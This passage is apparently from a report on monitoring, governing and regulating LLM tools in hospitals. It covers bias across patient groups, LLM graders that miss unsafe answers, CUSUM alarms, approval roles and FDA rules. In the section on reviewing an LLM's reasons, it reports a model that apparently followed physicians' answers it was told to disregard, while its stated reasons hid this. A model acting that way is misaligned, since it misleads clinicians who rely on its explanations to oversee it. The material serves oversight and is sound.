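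One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as the patient's own. Because the software logs each stage of its work separately, the team could trace the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two.

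The feedback figures are less impressive than they look because they are shares of comments, not error rates per visit, and could reflect as few as 11 of 14 comments in September and 6 of 20 in December. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the comments may come mostly from enthusiastic early users. They point out that clinicians kept commenting, which suggests they had not lost interest, but clinicians who had given up on the tool would no longer send complaints.

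Some bad failures are also easy to miss in the rubric scores. The latest version had a median of 94%, and three quarters of its scores were at least 80%, but the standard deviation was 29 points. A spread that wide is possible only if a sizable minority of notes scored very low.

Shah and colleagues do not break down any of the four parts by patient group. They report that 65% of the cases involved female patients and that ages ranged from 9 to 91, but give no separate scores, complaints or failure rates for any group. The test set would not support much of a breakdown anyway, because its 736 real cases came from only 168 patients. A group that made up 5% of those patients would have about eight people.

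Synthetic cases could fill that gap, but when clinicians judged whether cases were real, they correctly identified 86% of the synthetic ones, often because the speech was too polished and nobody interrupted anyone. A tool could pass a test on such cases and still fail with a patient who speaks hesitantly or through an interpreter.

Cost tracking can also affect fairness. Sending simpler steps to smaller models cut computing costs by an estimated 20% to 30% without changing the median score. But the median can stay the same even if notes get worse for a small group, and detecting this requires scores for each group.

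Other deployments may have less monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live goes further than the evidence, because a hospital may have a process that its researchers didn't write about, and 12 studies can't represent all hospitals. The result does mean that hospitals have few published examples to copy. Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, also describe the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse.

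### Can one LLM grade another?

Expert review is expensive, so many teams have an LLM grade the outputs. The Hyperscribe team used one to apply its scoring guides to about 57,000 notes. The team found that writing a guide cost about $29.50 when a clinician did it and 2 cents when an LLM did.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLM graders. In the studies that compared the graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. Graders can favor the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Randomizing the order of answers and hiding which model wrote them can reduce some of these biases.

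A high rate of agreement can mislead when errors are rare. If 4% of outputs are unsafe, a grader that approves everything will agree with clinicians 96% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and would be 0 for this grader. A hospital should also check what share of unsafe outputs the grader catches.

The safety test by Feier and colleagues shows where an automated grader can fail. GPT-5 scored the answers of eleven models, including its own, and clinicians then checked about 10% of them. Most of their corrections concerned dangerous situations such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions. GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. It also missed some unjustified changes in advice between patient groups.

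If the grader and the tool share a bias, the monitoring results can look fair even when the advice isn't. For example, if a tool fails to recommend a needed electrocardiogram twice as often for women as for men, and the grader also tends not to think of heart disease in women, the grader may miss many of those errors and record similar error rates for both sexes.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that wrongly omits an electrocardiogram | 10% | 20% |
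| Share of these omissions that the grader catches | 80% | 40% |
| Omissions in the monitoring results | 8% | 8% |

A grader from a different company may help, but models from different companies can share a bias, as those in the *Nature Medicine* study did. A better safeguard is to have clinicians grade a random sample of cases from each group and measure what the grader misses in each. The hospital can also change the patient's identity in a logged case, keep the advice the same and see whether the grade changes.

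### How many outputs does someone have to read?

Suppose a tool gives unsafe advice to 8% of patients in a group that makes up 5% of all patients, and to 4% of everyone else. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these two rates and *f* the small group's share of the sample. The formula used for the Penda trial, adapted to groups of unequal size, gives the number of outputs to review for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level:

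*N* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*f* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *f*)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. In a simple random sample, *f* is 0.05, so

*N* = 7.85 × [0.0736/0.05 + 0.0384/0.95] / 0.0016 ≈ 7,400

Only about 370 of these outputs would come from the small group. If the hospital instead samples both groups equally, *f* is 0.5 and *N* falls to about 1,100, or 550 from each group. At five minutes per output, equal sampling reduces review time from about 620 hours to 92. The hospital must then weight the results to get the overall rate, because the plain average of this sample would be 6%, while the true rate is 4.2%.

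Equal sampling saves reading time, but the number of patients in the small group still limits how quickly outputs can be collected. A clinic with 2,000 consultations a month would see 100 patients from that group, so collecting 550 outputs would take more than five months even if reviewers read every one. By then the tool would have given unsafe advice to about 22 more of these patients than at the 4% rate.

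These figures assume that reviewers recognize every unsafe answer. If they miss half of them in both groups, the apparent rates become 4% and 2%, and a sample split equally between the groups has to grow to about 2,300 outputs. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 5% versus 4%, would take about 13,500 outputs, even with equal sampling and perfect reviewers.

Finding no dangerous answers in a small sample is weak reassurance. If reviewers find none in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%. Only about 15 of those outputs would come from the small group, so the true rate for that group could be as high as 18%.

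### When the hospital doesn't know who is in which group

Hospitals can compare a model's performance across groups only if they record which groups patients belong to. In the study of the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues checked performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that the model's performance was closely associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But race was unknown in 2% to 8% of encounters, depending on the health system. At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, encounters with no recorded race outnumbered those with Asian patients by seven to one.

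Leaving these patients out can hide a problem, because clerks may fail to record the details of people who arrive unconscious or need an interpreter. Suppose a hospital has recorded the language of 500 of its 600 Somali-speaking patients. If 4% of those 500 and 14% of the other 100 received unsafe advice, the hospital would report a rate of 4% for the group, although the true rate would be 5.7%.

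Even with complete records, some groups have too few cases to measure the model's performance precisely. Among nearly 104,000 encounters at MetroHealth, only 30 involved Asian patients with sepsis. If the model caught 60% of those cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 42% to 78%. Wong and colleagues combined American Indian, Native Hawaiian, Middle Eastern and multiracial patients, among others, into one category, which had seven sepsis cases at MetroHealth. Merging groups increases the number of cases, but good results for one group can then hide bad results for another.

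Some of the characteristics that matter most for LLMs may have no field in the record. Homelessness had one of the largest effects in the counterfactual tests, but a clinician may mention it only in the text of a note.

A hospital can avoid part of this difficulty with a counterfactual test. Each month it can rerun a sample of logged notes through the model with the patient's stated identity changed, and count how often the output shifts in each direction. It doesn't need many patients from a group, because it can change the identity in almost any note to that group's. The test would miss problems that come from the group's own records, such as stigmatizing language or missing test results, so the hospital still has to review real cases.

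### Alarms and false alarms

A hospital that tests for a gap every month will eventually find one by chance. With one comparison a month at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If it tests ten groups each month, it should expect about six false alarms a year. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop taking the alarms seriously.

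One solution is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time. If *x* is the gap between two groups in a given month and *k* is a gap small enough to tolerate, the running total *S* is

*S*(this month) = max(0, *S*(last month) + *x* − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit. Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of 2 percentage points and sets the limit at 6. Monthly gaps of 1, 3, 5, 4 and 5 points give *S* values of 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9, so the alarm sounds in the fifth month. A single month with a 7-point gap raises *S* from 0 to only 5, which doesn't set off the alarm.

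*KAISEN* (2026) applies this method to differences in error rates between patient groups. It reports the average time before a false alarm and the time taken to detect a real change. A higher alarm limit makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of real problems. The paper presents this work as an initial probe and notes that few researchers have applied such methods to fairness in clinical AI.

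A CUSUM can also miss a gap that has grown. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested one on 21 combinations of model and dataset, mostly from outside medicine, in which researchers had simulated a loss of fairness. The CUSUM flagged nine almost immediately, because their gaps had been above the tolerated limit of 0.1 from the start, and five more after seven or eight time steps. It never flagged the other seven. In one of these, the gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay above 0.1 long enough to trigger the alarm.

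### When to pause a tool

There seems to be no accepted threshold for pausing an LLM tool, so each hospital has to choose its own. It should do this before launch, because staff who depend on the tool, or managers who have paid for it, may later excuse a bad result.

Some events justify a pause after a single case, without a test of statistical significance. Shah and colleagues list one patient's data contaminating another's, with the cause still unclear, as an example of a problem that needed longer investigation. A wrong allergy or medication list could kill someone.

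Gradual problems are harder to confirm. If reviewers find 8 unsafe outputs among 100 from a small group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 13%, which includes the 4% rate for everyone else. A rule that requires statistical proof would leave the tool running for months, and it would protect small groups least because evidence about them accumulates most slowly. A sensible compromise is to investigate on weak evidence but require stronger evidence for a full pause. During the investigation, the hospital can return to the previous version or switch the tool off for one type of complaint, such as chest pain.

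The right threshold also depends on how often clinicians make unsafe decisions without the tool. If they would do so for 10% of patients in the small group, a tool that reduced this to 8% would still help those patients, even if it helped everyone else more. Pausing the tool would remove this inequality but make care worse for both groups. To tell whether the tool is helping or harming the small group, a hospital needs to measure clinicians' unaided decisions before launch.

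A hospital can keep monitoring an LLM tool while its use is paused. When the four health systems switched to the new Epic model, they kept calculating the old model's scores without using them for alerts, much as Penda did with the hidden alerts for its comparison group. A hospital can likewise test a repaired version of its tool on current patients before anyone acts on its advice. The repaired version should have to pass this test for the group that prompted the pause, which would again take hundreds of cases from that group.

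## Who in a hospital should approve, watch and stop these tools?

Senior leaders should approve any LLM tool that advises on care, a named team should monitor it, and a named clinician should be able to switch it off the same day. The main US guidance covers approval and monitoring in some detail, but gives nobody explicit power to stop a tool.

### One tool, from request to withdrawal

Suppose the head of an emergency department asks for software that reads triage notes and suggests tests. US hospitals can largely choose who decides at each stage. The table shows one workable arrangement. It combines common features of published guidance with the kinds of tests described earlier.

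| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Department head | The problem to solve, and how staff handle it now | The hospital's AI committee |
| Risk rating | AI committee | What happens to a patient if the advice is wrong and nobody notices | Patient-safety officer, who can raise the rating |
| Vendor questions | Purchasing and IT staff | Test results by patient group, handling of data, notice of model changes | Privacy or security officer |
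| Local validation | Data team, with clinicians from other departments | Results on the hospital's own cases, including pairs that differ only in identity | AI committee |
| Limited launch | AI committee | Validation results and a monitoring plan | Chief medical officer |
| Full use | Executive leaders | Errors and complaints from the limited launch, by patient group | Chief medical officer or the board |
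| Review | Named monitoring lead | Logs, sampled cases and incident reports | Any of a few named clinicians, who can suspend the tool |
| Withdrawal | Chief medical officer | Limits agreed before launch | Nobody, for a temporary stop |

Someone other than the person who wants the tool should have the power to refuse it. A department head who has spent a year arguing for the software will find it hard to judge disappointing test results fairly.

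If counterfactual tests during local validation showed that the software suggested an electrocardiogram less often for women, the committee could refuse the software even if its average accuracy was excellent.

Withdrawing a tool also takes preparation. Nurses who have relied on the software for two years need another way to work when it is switched off, and some practice with that method beforehand.

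### Rating the risk

A scheme published in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in 2026 sorts clinical uses of LLMs into four tiers by how much harm an error could do.

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Scheduling, billing questions, general patient education | Local procedures, approved instructions, human sign-off before anything goes to the public |
| Moderate | Summaries of records, suggested diagnostic steps from a guideline | Clinician review of every output, training, audit logs |
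| High | Personalized treatment recommendations, real-time advice in critical care | Formal validation, approval by several disciplines, continuous monitoring, control over model updates |
| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing | No routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials, patient consent and human override |

Utah's prescription pilot would enter the top tier once the AI renewed a prescription without a physician's prior approval. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial, is harder to place because it can suggest a guideline-based test and comment on a particular patient's treatment in the same visit, which puts it in both the moderate and high tiers. A cautious committee would rate such a tool by its riskiest expected use.

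*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* proposes three risk tiers based on how serious an error would be, whether staff could reverse the decision, and how much human judgment the task needs. The same output can therefore be acceptable on one ward but not on another. The tiers come from structured expert judgment because intensive care lacks prospective trials of LLMs.

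Both schemes could underrate bias. In the *BMJ* scheme, the main safeguard for a moderate-risk tool is that a clinician reviews each output, but clinicians seldom notice biased advice when it is plausible. A tool that summarizes records could leave out slightly more when the patient uses an interpreter, and no single summary would look dangerous. A hospital could correct this by requiring every tool rated moderate risk or higher to be tested for each patient group.

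### How Stanford approved ChatEHR

Stanford Medicine has published an unusually detailed account of how it approved ChatEHR, the system that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Stanford's own staff built and ran the system and wrote the evaluation, so the results lack an outside check.

ChatEHR grew out of SecureGPT, a web application that Stanford opened in January 2024 for staff to use LLMs with patient data inside its secure systems. Staff had to copy and paste from the chart, which discouraged them from using SecureGPT. ChatEHR retrieves the record automatically. Besides providing a chat window, it runs "automations", which apply a fixed instruction to many records, for example to find patients who might qualify for hospice care.

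In 2023, Stanford set up the Responsible AI Lifecycle, a process that its AI projects follow. Staff rate a project's risk, assess whether the tool is fair, useful and reliable, and plan how to monitor it. Some projects also get an ethics assessment, which collects views on benefits, burdens, equity and whether to notify patients.

Small pilots came before any wide release. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, about two thirds of the draft patient histories were usable. In a pilot of a tool that drafted nurses' shift summaries, one draft in eight was usable, and the team concluded that the instructions and data needed substantial work.

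ChatEHR's chat window had 15 users in January 2025 and 150 when its pilot ended in June. The team interviewed and surveyed users, then added features they had asked for, such as a choice of dates. To choose the model's standing instructions, the team tested three versions on ten patients' records, and a physician scored the 150 answers. This was a small test, given that the instructions now apply to every conversation. The chosen version tells the model to rely only on the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge, which keeps ChatEHR closer to a tool for reading records than to one that recommends treatment.

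The team then had another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare summaries with the underlying records. It counted hallucinations (claims with no basis in the record) and inaccuracies (claims that contradict the record). The team repeated the check after launch.

| | July 2025 | September 9 to December 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
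| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

Common errors in the July sample included events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and actions attributed to the wrong person. Executive leaders saw the pilot's findings in August and approved a release to the whole organization, which began on September 9. The tool's summaries averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each, and the leaders relied on clinicians to catch the ones that mattered. A training video told users to verify the output before using it for decisions, but the experiments on automation bias suggest such advice only partly works.

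The number of unsupported claims also varied widely between summaries after launch, which the averages don't show. If half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim and the overall average was 2.33, the other half must have averaged about four. But a raw count is hard to interpret because a wrong date counts the same as a wrong drug.

### What ChatEHR achieved

About three months after launch, 1,075 of the roughly 7,000 people with access had completed the training, and about 100 used the chat window each day. Around 5% of users rated its answers, and two thirds of those ratings were positive. Users most often asked for a summary.

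Clinicians can agree with an automation's suggestion without changing the patient's care. They gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed as suitable were then referred to inpatient hospice care. For surgical patients who might need a medical team's help, the figures were 78% and 50%.

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saves $6 million in its first year, but they make generous assumptions. For the chat window, they assume that 100 people each ask three questions a day and save ten minutes per question. At $120 an hour, those 50 hours a day are worth about $2.2 million over 365 days. Nobody measured the ten minutes, and if the saving were three minutes, the figure would be about $660,000. The team acknowledges that saved minutes often come in fragments too short for other work. Some of the projected benefit from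 the automations is extra revenue, including at least $2.4 million a year from moving suitable patients to a less intensive site and freeing beds.

The evaluation did not measure patients' health. It includes one promising case, in which pathologists could not identify a cancer after almost 70 stains of a lymph node. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which helped them reach a definite answer. A single case can't show how often the tool helps or how often its errors mislead people.

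Shah and colleagues recommend tracking performance across patient subgroups and warn that unequal data can cause unequal results, but the main text of their paper gives no error rates by group. More than half of the sessions used records from other institutions, so it would be useful to know whether summaries are less accurate for patients treated at several hospitals.

### Guidance for everyone else

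Few hospitals can build their own system. For the rest, the main US reference is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and AI companies. The guidance has seven elements.

| Element | What it asks of a hospital |
|---|---|
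| Policies and governance | Put someone with technical expertise in charge, write policies and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and, when appropriate, tell patients that AI directly affects their care |
| Data security and use | Encrypt data, limit access and restrict what vendors may do with it |
| Quality monitoring | Ask how the vendor tested the tool, then check it regularly, most often if it informs clinical decisions |
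| Blinded incident reporting | Report AI-related harm and near misses to an independent body without revealing the hospital's identity |
| Risk and bias assessment | Ask which populations the vendor tested, then look for bias before and after launch |
| Education and training | Teach staff what each tool is for and where it fails |

The guidance is voluntary, and Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a law firm's summary, describes it as non-binding. It leaves much to judgment. For example, hospitals should address bias "when possible", and the guidance sets no limit on the gap between groups that they may accept.

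More practical instructions followed on May 27, 2026, when CHAI (2026) released playbooks covering eight areas, including policy, risk assessment and vendor management. The playbooks, which more than 100 healthcare organizations helped develop, contain baseline controls, examples and tools. They also serve as a framework for the voluntary certification that the Joint Commission launched a few days later.

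Joint Commission reviewers assess an organization's governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and training and transparency. According to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026), they may check whether a hospital has written rules on permitted and prohibited uses and a solid plan for finding and reducing bias. They do not certify products or, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, evaluate whether a particular use is appropriate.

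A certified hospital could therefore have an excellent committee and still run a model that rates women's chest pain as less urgent. Certification makes it more likely that someone is looking for this problem, but patients and hospital marketing departments would be wrong to treat it as proof that the model's advice is fair.

In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification. Its announcement describes evaluation and monitoring for safety, performance and bias but gives no results (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). The American College of Radiology will run a more specialized program that evaluates how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

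Runquist offers health-system leaders a narrower set of four instructions, aimed at racial bias: govern before deploying, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical workflows and make disparities visible. These draw on existing frameworks, including CHAI's. Runquist adds a list of which leaders should make which decisions, which makes it harder for each leader to assume that another has dealt with bias.

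William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Dive that the organization had considered prescribing who should sit on the governance body. It decided against this because in a small hospital "sometimes the chief operating officer is the same person who's fixing the boiler". This flexibility makes certification possible for small hospitals, but hospitals with the same certificate can have very different amounts of expertise.

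### Hospitals that can't test their tools

The best evidence on how many hospitals test their tools is about older predictive models, not LLMs. A *Health Affairs* study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 65% of US hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and only 44% for bias. The data came from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, according to MedTech Dive.

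In the 2024 round of that survey, most hospitals reported evaluating their predictive AI for both accuracy and bias. This may be progress, but the figures may not be directly comparable, since Nong's team counted only tests on local data. Neither round shows how well hospitals tested, because a hospital that compared two groups once could answer yes, as could one that checks ten groups every month.

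Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Most hospitals don't build their own, and 79% of those with predictive models used some from their EHR supplier. Nong said in a University of Minnesota research brief that the growing gap between hospitals "threatens equitable treatment and patient safety", because poorer ones buy products that may not suit their patients.

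This is a fairness problem even if the model treats every group the same within each hospital. Suppose a richer hospital and a poorer one buy the same tool, which often misreads notes written through an interpreter. The richer hospital finds and corrects the fault, but the poorer one never checks for it. Patients at the poorer hospital, who are likely to be poorer themselves, then get worse advice.

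Differences in hospital size widen the gap, because this monitoring takes as many hours in a small hospital as in a large one. By the earlier calculation, reviewers would need about 92 hours to detect a doubling of unsafe advice in a small group of patients. That is less than two seconds per visit in a hospital with 200,000 visits a year, but more than a minute per visit in one with 5,000.

A small hospital may also have too few patients from some groups to test the tool. If a group makes up 5% of 5,000 annual visits, or 250 visits, collecting the 550 outputs needed from that group would take over two years. By then the vendor would probably have changed the model.

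Most of the proposed remedies aim to share the cost. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support, evaluation tools and educational resources for hospitals that lack them. CHAI offers its playbooks for free, and its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) is a roadmap for community health centers in New York. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many uninsured and low-income patients. The Joint Commission and CHAI also suggest asking vendors whether they will validate a tool on a sample that resembles the buyer's patients.

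Free documents help least where staff are short. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* points out that care organizations often lack the staff and procedures to evaluate AI at all. Pooling their work would help more. If ten clinics, each with 5,000 visits a year, used the same version of a tool and combined their logs, they could collect the 550 outputs in under three months, and each would have about nine hours of reading. Pooled results could still hide a fault at one clinic, such as a laboratory that reports in unusual units, so each clinic would also need a few local checks.

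### Tools that nobody approved

An approval process can protect patients only from the tools it reviews. Clinicians at the Atlanta hospital described earlier used AI even though the hospital had not endorsed any tool, and any clinician can open a service such as OpenEvidence on her own phone. The hospital then has no log of her questions or the advice she received, and may not even know which product she used, so it can't test the advice for bias.

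Some clinicians use unapproved tools because they are unaware of the rules. Healthcare Dive reports that many providers don't know their organization's AI policies. Clinicians may also have a good reason to use an unapproved tool, and they will choose it if the approved one takes longer to use. Stanford's SecureGPT was secure and offered a choice of models, but it attracted limited use while it required copying and pasting.

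Banning these tools without offering an approved alternative would probably lead staff to hide their use. It is better to start by asking staff what they already use, without punishing them for answering. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* includes an anonymous survey for this purpose, an incident report form and a template mandate for a governance committee. The hospital can then offer an approved tool for the most common tasks and forbid specific practices, such as pasting identifiable records into a public chatbot.

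Staff now also build their own tools. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, argues that organizations need explicit boundaries for these tools, an accountable owner for each and oversight that continues after approval. Without an owner, a nurse's instructions for a model may stay in use long after she has left and the guideline they were based on has changed.

### Contracts and disclosure

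A hospital that buys a tool can demand from the vendor only what the contract provides. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend terms that define how the vendor may use exported data, keep that data to a minimum, prohibit the vendor from re-identifying patients and allow audits with penalties. They also advise hospitals to decide who will monitor the tool before they sign the contract.

The recommended audit right covers the vendor's use of data but not the quality of the tool's advice, so a hospital concerned about bias needs further terms. These could include advance notice of model changes, access to logs, permission to run counterfactual tests and share the results, and a right to end the contract if the tool's performance falls outside an agreed limit. Runquist supplies sample contract clauses for health systems. Vendors have more reason to accept such terms from a large system than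 from a single rural hospital, which is another argument for buying jointly.

Transparency from vendors matters more as the federal government narrows its disclosure requirements, including the rules on model cards. Hospitals have to ask for any information the law no longer requires vendors to provide.

Hospitals differ in how they tell patients about AI. The joint guidance recommends notifying patients when AI directly affects their care, but only "when appropriate", and obtaining consent where relevant. Hackensack Meridian tells patients that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. This is easier for the hospital than notifying everyone, but the patients most likely to ask are those who already know about AI and feel comfortable questioning a doctor. Shah and colleagues recommend specific notices when AI influences a care decision.

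It would be more useful to tell a patient when software has helped choose her test or treatment, and whom to contact if she thinks the choice was wrong, than to put a notice about AI on every form. Most visits now involve some AI, so such a notice would soon become meaningless.

### Who answers when advice causes harm?

Suppose the woman with the aching back goes home with an antacid and has a heart attack that night. The model didn't suggest an electrocardiogram, and the clinician accepted its advice. US malpractice claims generally depend on whether a clinician acted with reasonable care, so following the software would not by itself excuse him. The hospital chose the software and set the length of the visit, and the vendor built the tool and may have changed it the week before.

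Responsibility should fall on those who are able to prevent the harm. The clinician could have thought of heart disease in this patient. But if the model omits the electrocardiogram more often for women than for men, he could not have learned that from his own patients. Only the hospital and the vendor have enough records to detect the pattern, which is a strong reason to hold them responsible if they fail to look for it.

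*Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* reports that the US health department's civil rights office finalized a rule in April 2024 to make care organizations legally liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI. California's attorney general had earlier asked hospital executives how they dealt with bias in commercial tools.

Liability can also discourage hospitals from looking for problems, because a hospital that finds a bias creates evidence against itself. One answer is blinded reporting, which lets hospitals learn from one another's mistakes without exposing themselves. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, the patient-safety organization, opened its network to AI errors in August. But a blinded report doesn't help the injured patient, who still needs to learn what happened and have a way to seek compensation.

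### Are committees too slow, or too weak?

One objection to this oversight is that committees delay useful tools while clinicians start using tools without waiting for approval. Stanford's team conceived ChatEHR in November 2023 and released it 22 months later. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians started using OpenEvidence in about two and a half years.

But Stanford spent most of those months building and testing prototypes. The leaders received the pilot's findings in August 2025, and the release began on September 9. A hospital with no data team and a committee that meets four times a year would be slower, so Stanford's speed should not be treated as typical.

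Risk tiers are the usual response to the complaint about delay, because they let a committee approve scheduling software with little review and spend its time on triage advice. Walders described being asked whether AI in the laundry's washing machines needs review. He thought it didn't, because a washing machine makes no clinical decisions, and he suggested that every committee first ask whether its process applies.

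The complaint that committees lack power is harder to answer, because a vendor can add an LLM feature to an EHR the hospital already owns, and a committee that reviews only purchases may never see it. The joint guidance requires regular updates to the board, but a board that meets every few months can't respond to unsafe advice the same day. A committee has real power only if the IT department refuses to activate a clinical AI feature without the committee's approval and a named clinician can suspend the feature without waiting for a meeting.

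Committees may also leave out the people most likely to notice unfair advice. In an episode of KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help govern it, alongside regulators and review boards. The joint guidance says only that a governance team could include patients and caregivers. A patient who relies on an interpreter might ask whether anyone has tested the tool on interpreted visits, which executives could easily overlook.

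### Does governance improve patients' health?

The evidence so far concerns process. Stanford measured use, errors and money, and Nong's study measured whether hospitals ran tests, so neither can show that oversight prevents harm. The Penda studies in Kenya come closer to showing this, because clinicians resolved more red alerts once managers began coaching them. This is good evidence that management changes how clinicians use a tool, but neither Penda study separated management's effect on patients' health from the software's.

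Researchers could test the effect of certification by introducing the same review process to hospitals in random order. They could then compare the rate of serious errors, in each group of patients, between hospitals that had started and those still waiting. Simply comparing certified and uncertified hospitals would be a less fair test and would not settle whether certification helps, because the first hospitals to seek it will probably be richer and better staffed.

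## What do regulators require?

US law requires little of most LLM tools that advise clinicians. Congress exempted much decision support from medical-device regulation in 2016. From December 28, 2026, developers of health-record software will no longer have to disclose details of the predictive models they supply. The main federal rule on fairness applies to hospitals, which often lack those details. The European Union will require more of developers, but most of its new requirements don't take effect until December 2027 or August 2028.

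### When advice counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Makers of riskier devices usually need the agency's authorization before they sell them, and they must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means for an LLM tool |
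|---|---|
| The software does not analyze medical images or signals | It can use a cardiologist's written report but not the electrocardiogram tracing |
| It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline | Notes, test results and published studies normally qualify |
| It supports or advises a health professional | A chatbot that advises patients does not qualify |
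| It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she need not rely primarily on it | Open to dispute |

In the hypothetical consultation, the software reads a typed note and advises a clinician to order an electrocardiogram and a troponin test. Whether the FDA regulates the software therefore depends on whether its developer intends it to let the clinician review the basis for that advice. A tool can remain exempt even if busy clinicians never review it.

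### Can a clinician review an LLM's reasons?

A conventional drug-interaction warning is easy to review because it names the two drugs and a source that the clinician can look up. For more complex software, FDA guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. The developer of an LLM tool can describe its training and testing in general terms, but can't fully trace how the model produced a particular piece of advice.

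An LLM can give reasons for its advice, but it generates them in the same way as the advice, and they may leave out what influenced that advice. In Everett's trial, the researchers told the model to disregard the physicians' answers, yet it seems to have followed those answers. A list of symptoms supporting its diagnosis would not have revealed this.

A developer could reply that human explanations have the same weakness. When a cardiologist suggests a test, a colleague judges the argument on its merits without knowing what prompted the suggestion. The statute doesn't define "basis". If it means the facts and guidelines that support a recommendation, an LLM that quotes the record accurately and cites real sources could meet the condition. If it means the process that produced the recommendation, an LLM's stated reasons are not enough.

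Neither reading protects much against bias. The model could correctly cite nausea and normal vital signs as its reasons for suggesting an antacid to the woman with the aching back, and the clinician would still not know what it would have suggested for a man with the same symptoms.

Clinicians also need time to review the basis for a tool's recommendation. FDA guidance treats tools for urgent decisions as devices because a clinician may have no chance to check the software. An ordinary ten-minute appointment doesn't count as urgent in this sense, although it may leave just as little time for checking.

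### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support with a more lenient version. The old guidance generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the tool meets the other conditions. Because this is enforcement discretion, the software may still legally be a device, and the agency could change its policy.

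The change makes sense for some advice. A pregnant woman taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, should stop taking it, and listing a second option would not help. But the developer has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and an LLM can get this wrong. It might present an antacid as the only suitable response to possible heart symptoms, a mistake that a list of options might have exposed. A single recommendation may also encourage automation bias, although a list would be no safer if it left out the possible heart problem.

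Most generative tools in medicine have stayed outside device regulation. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek authorization, counts one LLM-enabled product, made by UpDoc and cleared by the FDA in December 2025. The two sources may define generative AI differently, since UpDoc's product has a conversational interface but uses a fixed protocol to determine the medical decisions.

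Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative work or on following established guidelines while they wait for clearer rules.

### The FDA's proposed risk grid

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes a grid with one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), lists four levels of independence.

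| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing action | Gives a risk score for a future heart attack or stroke |
| Directs someone to act | Strongly recommends emergency care |
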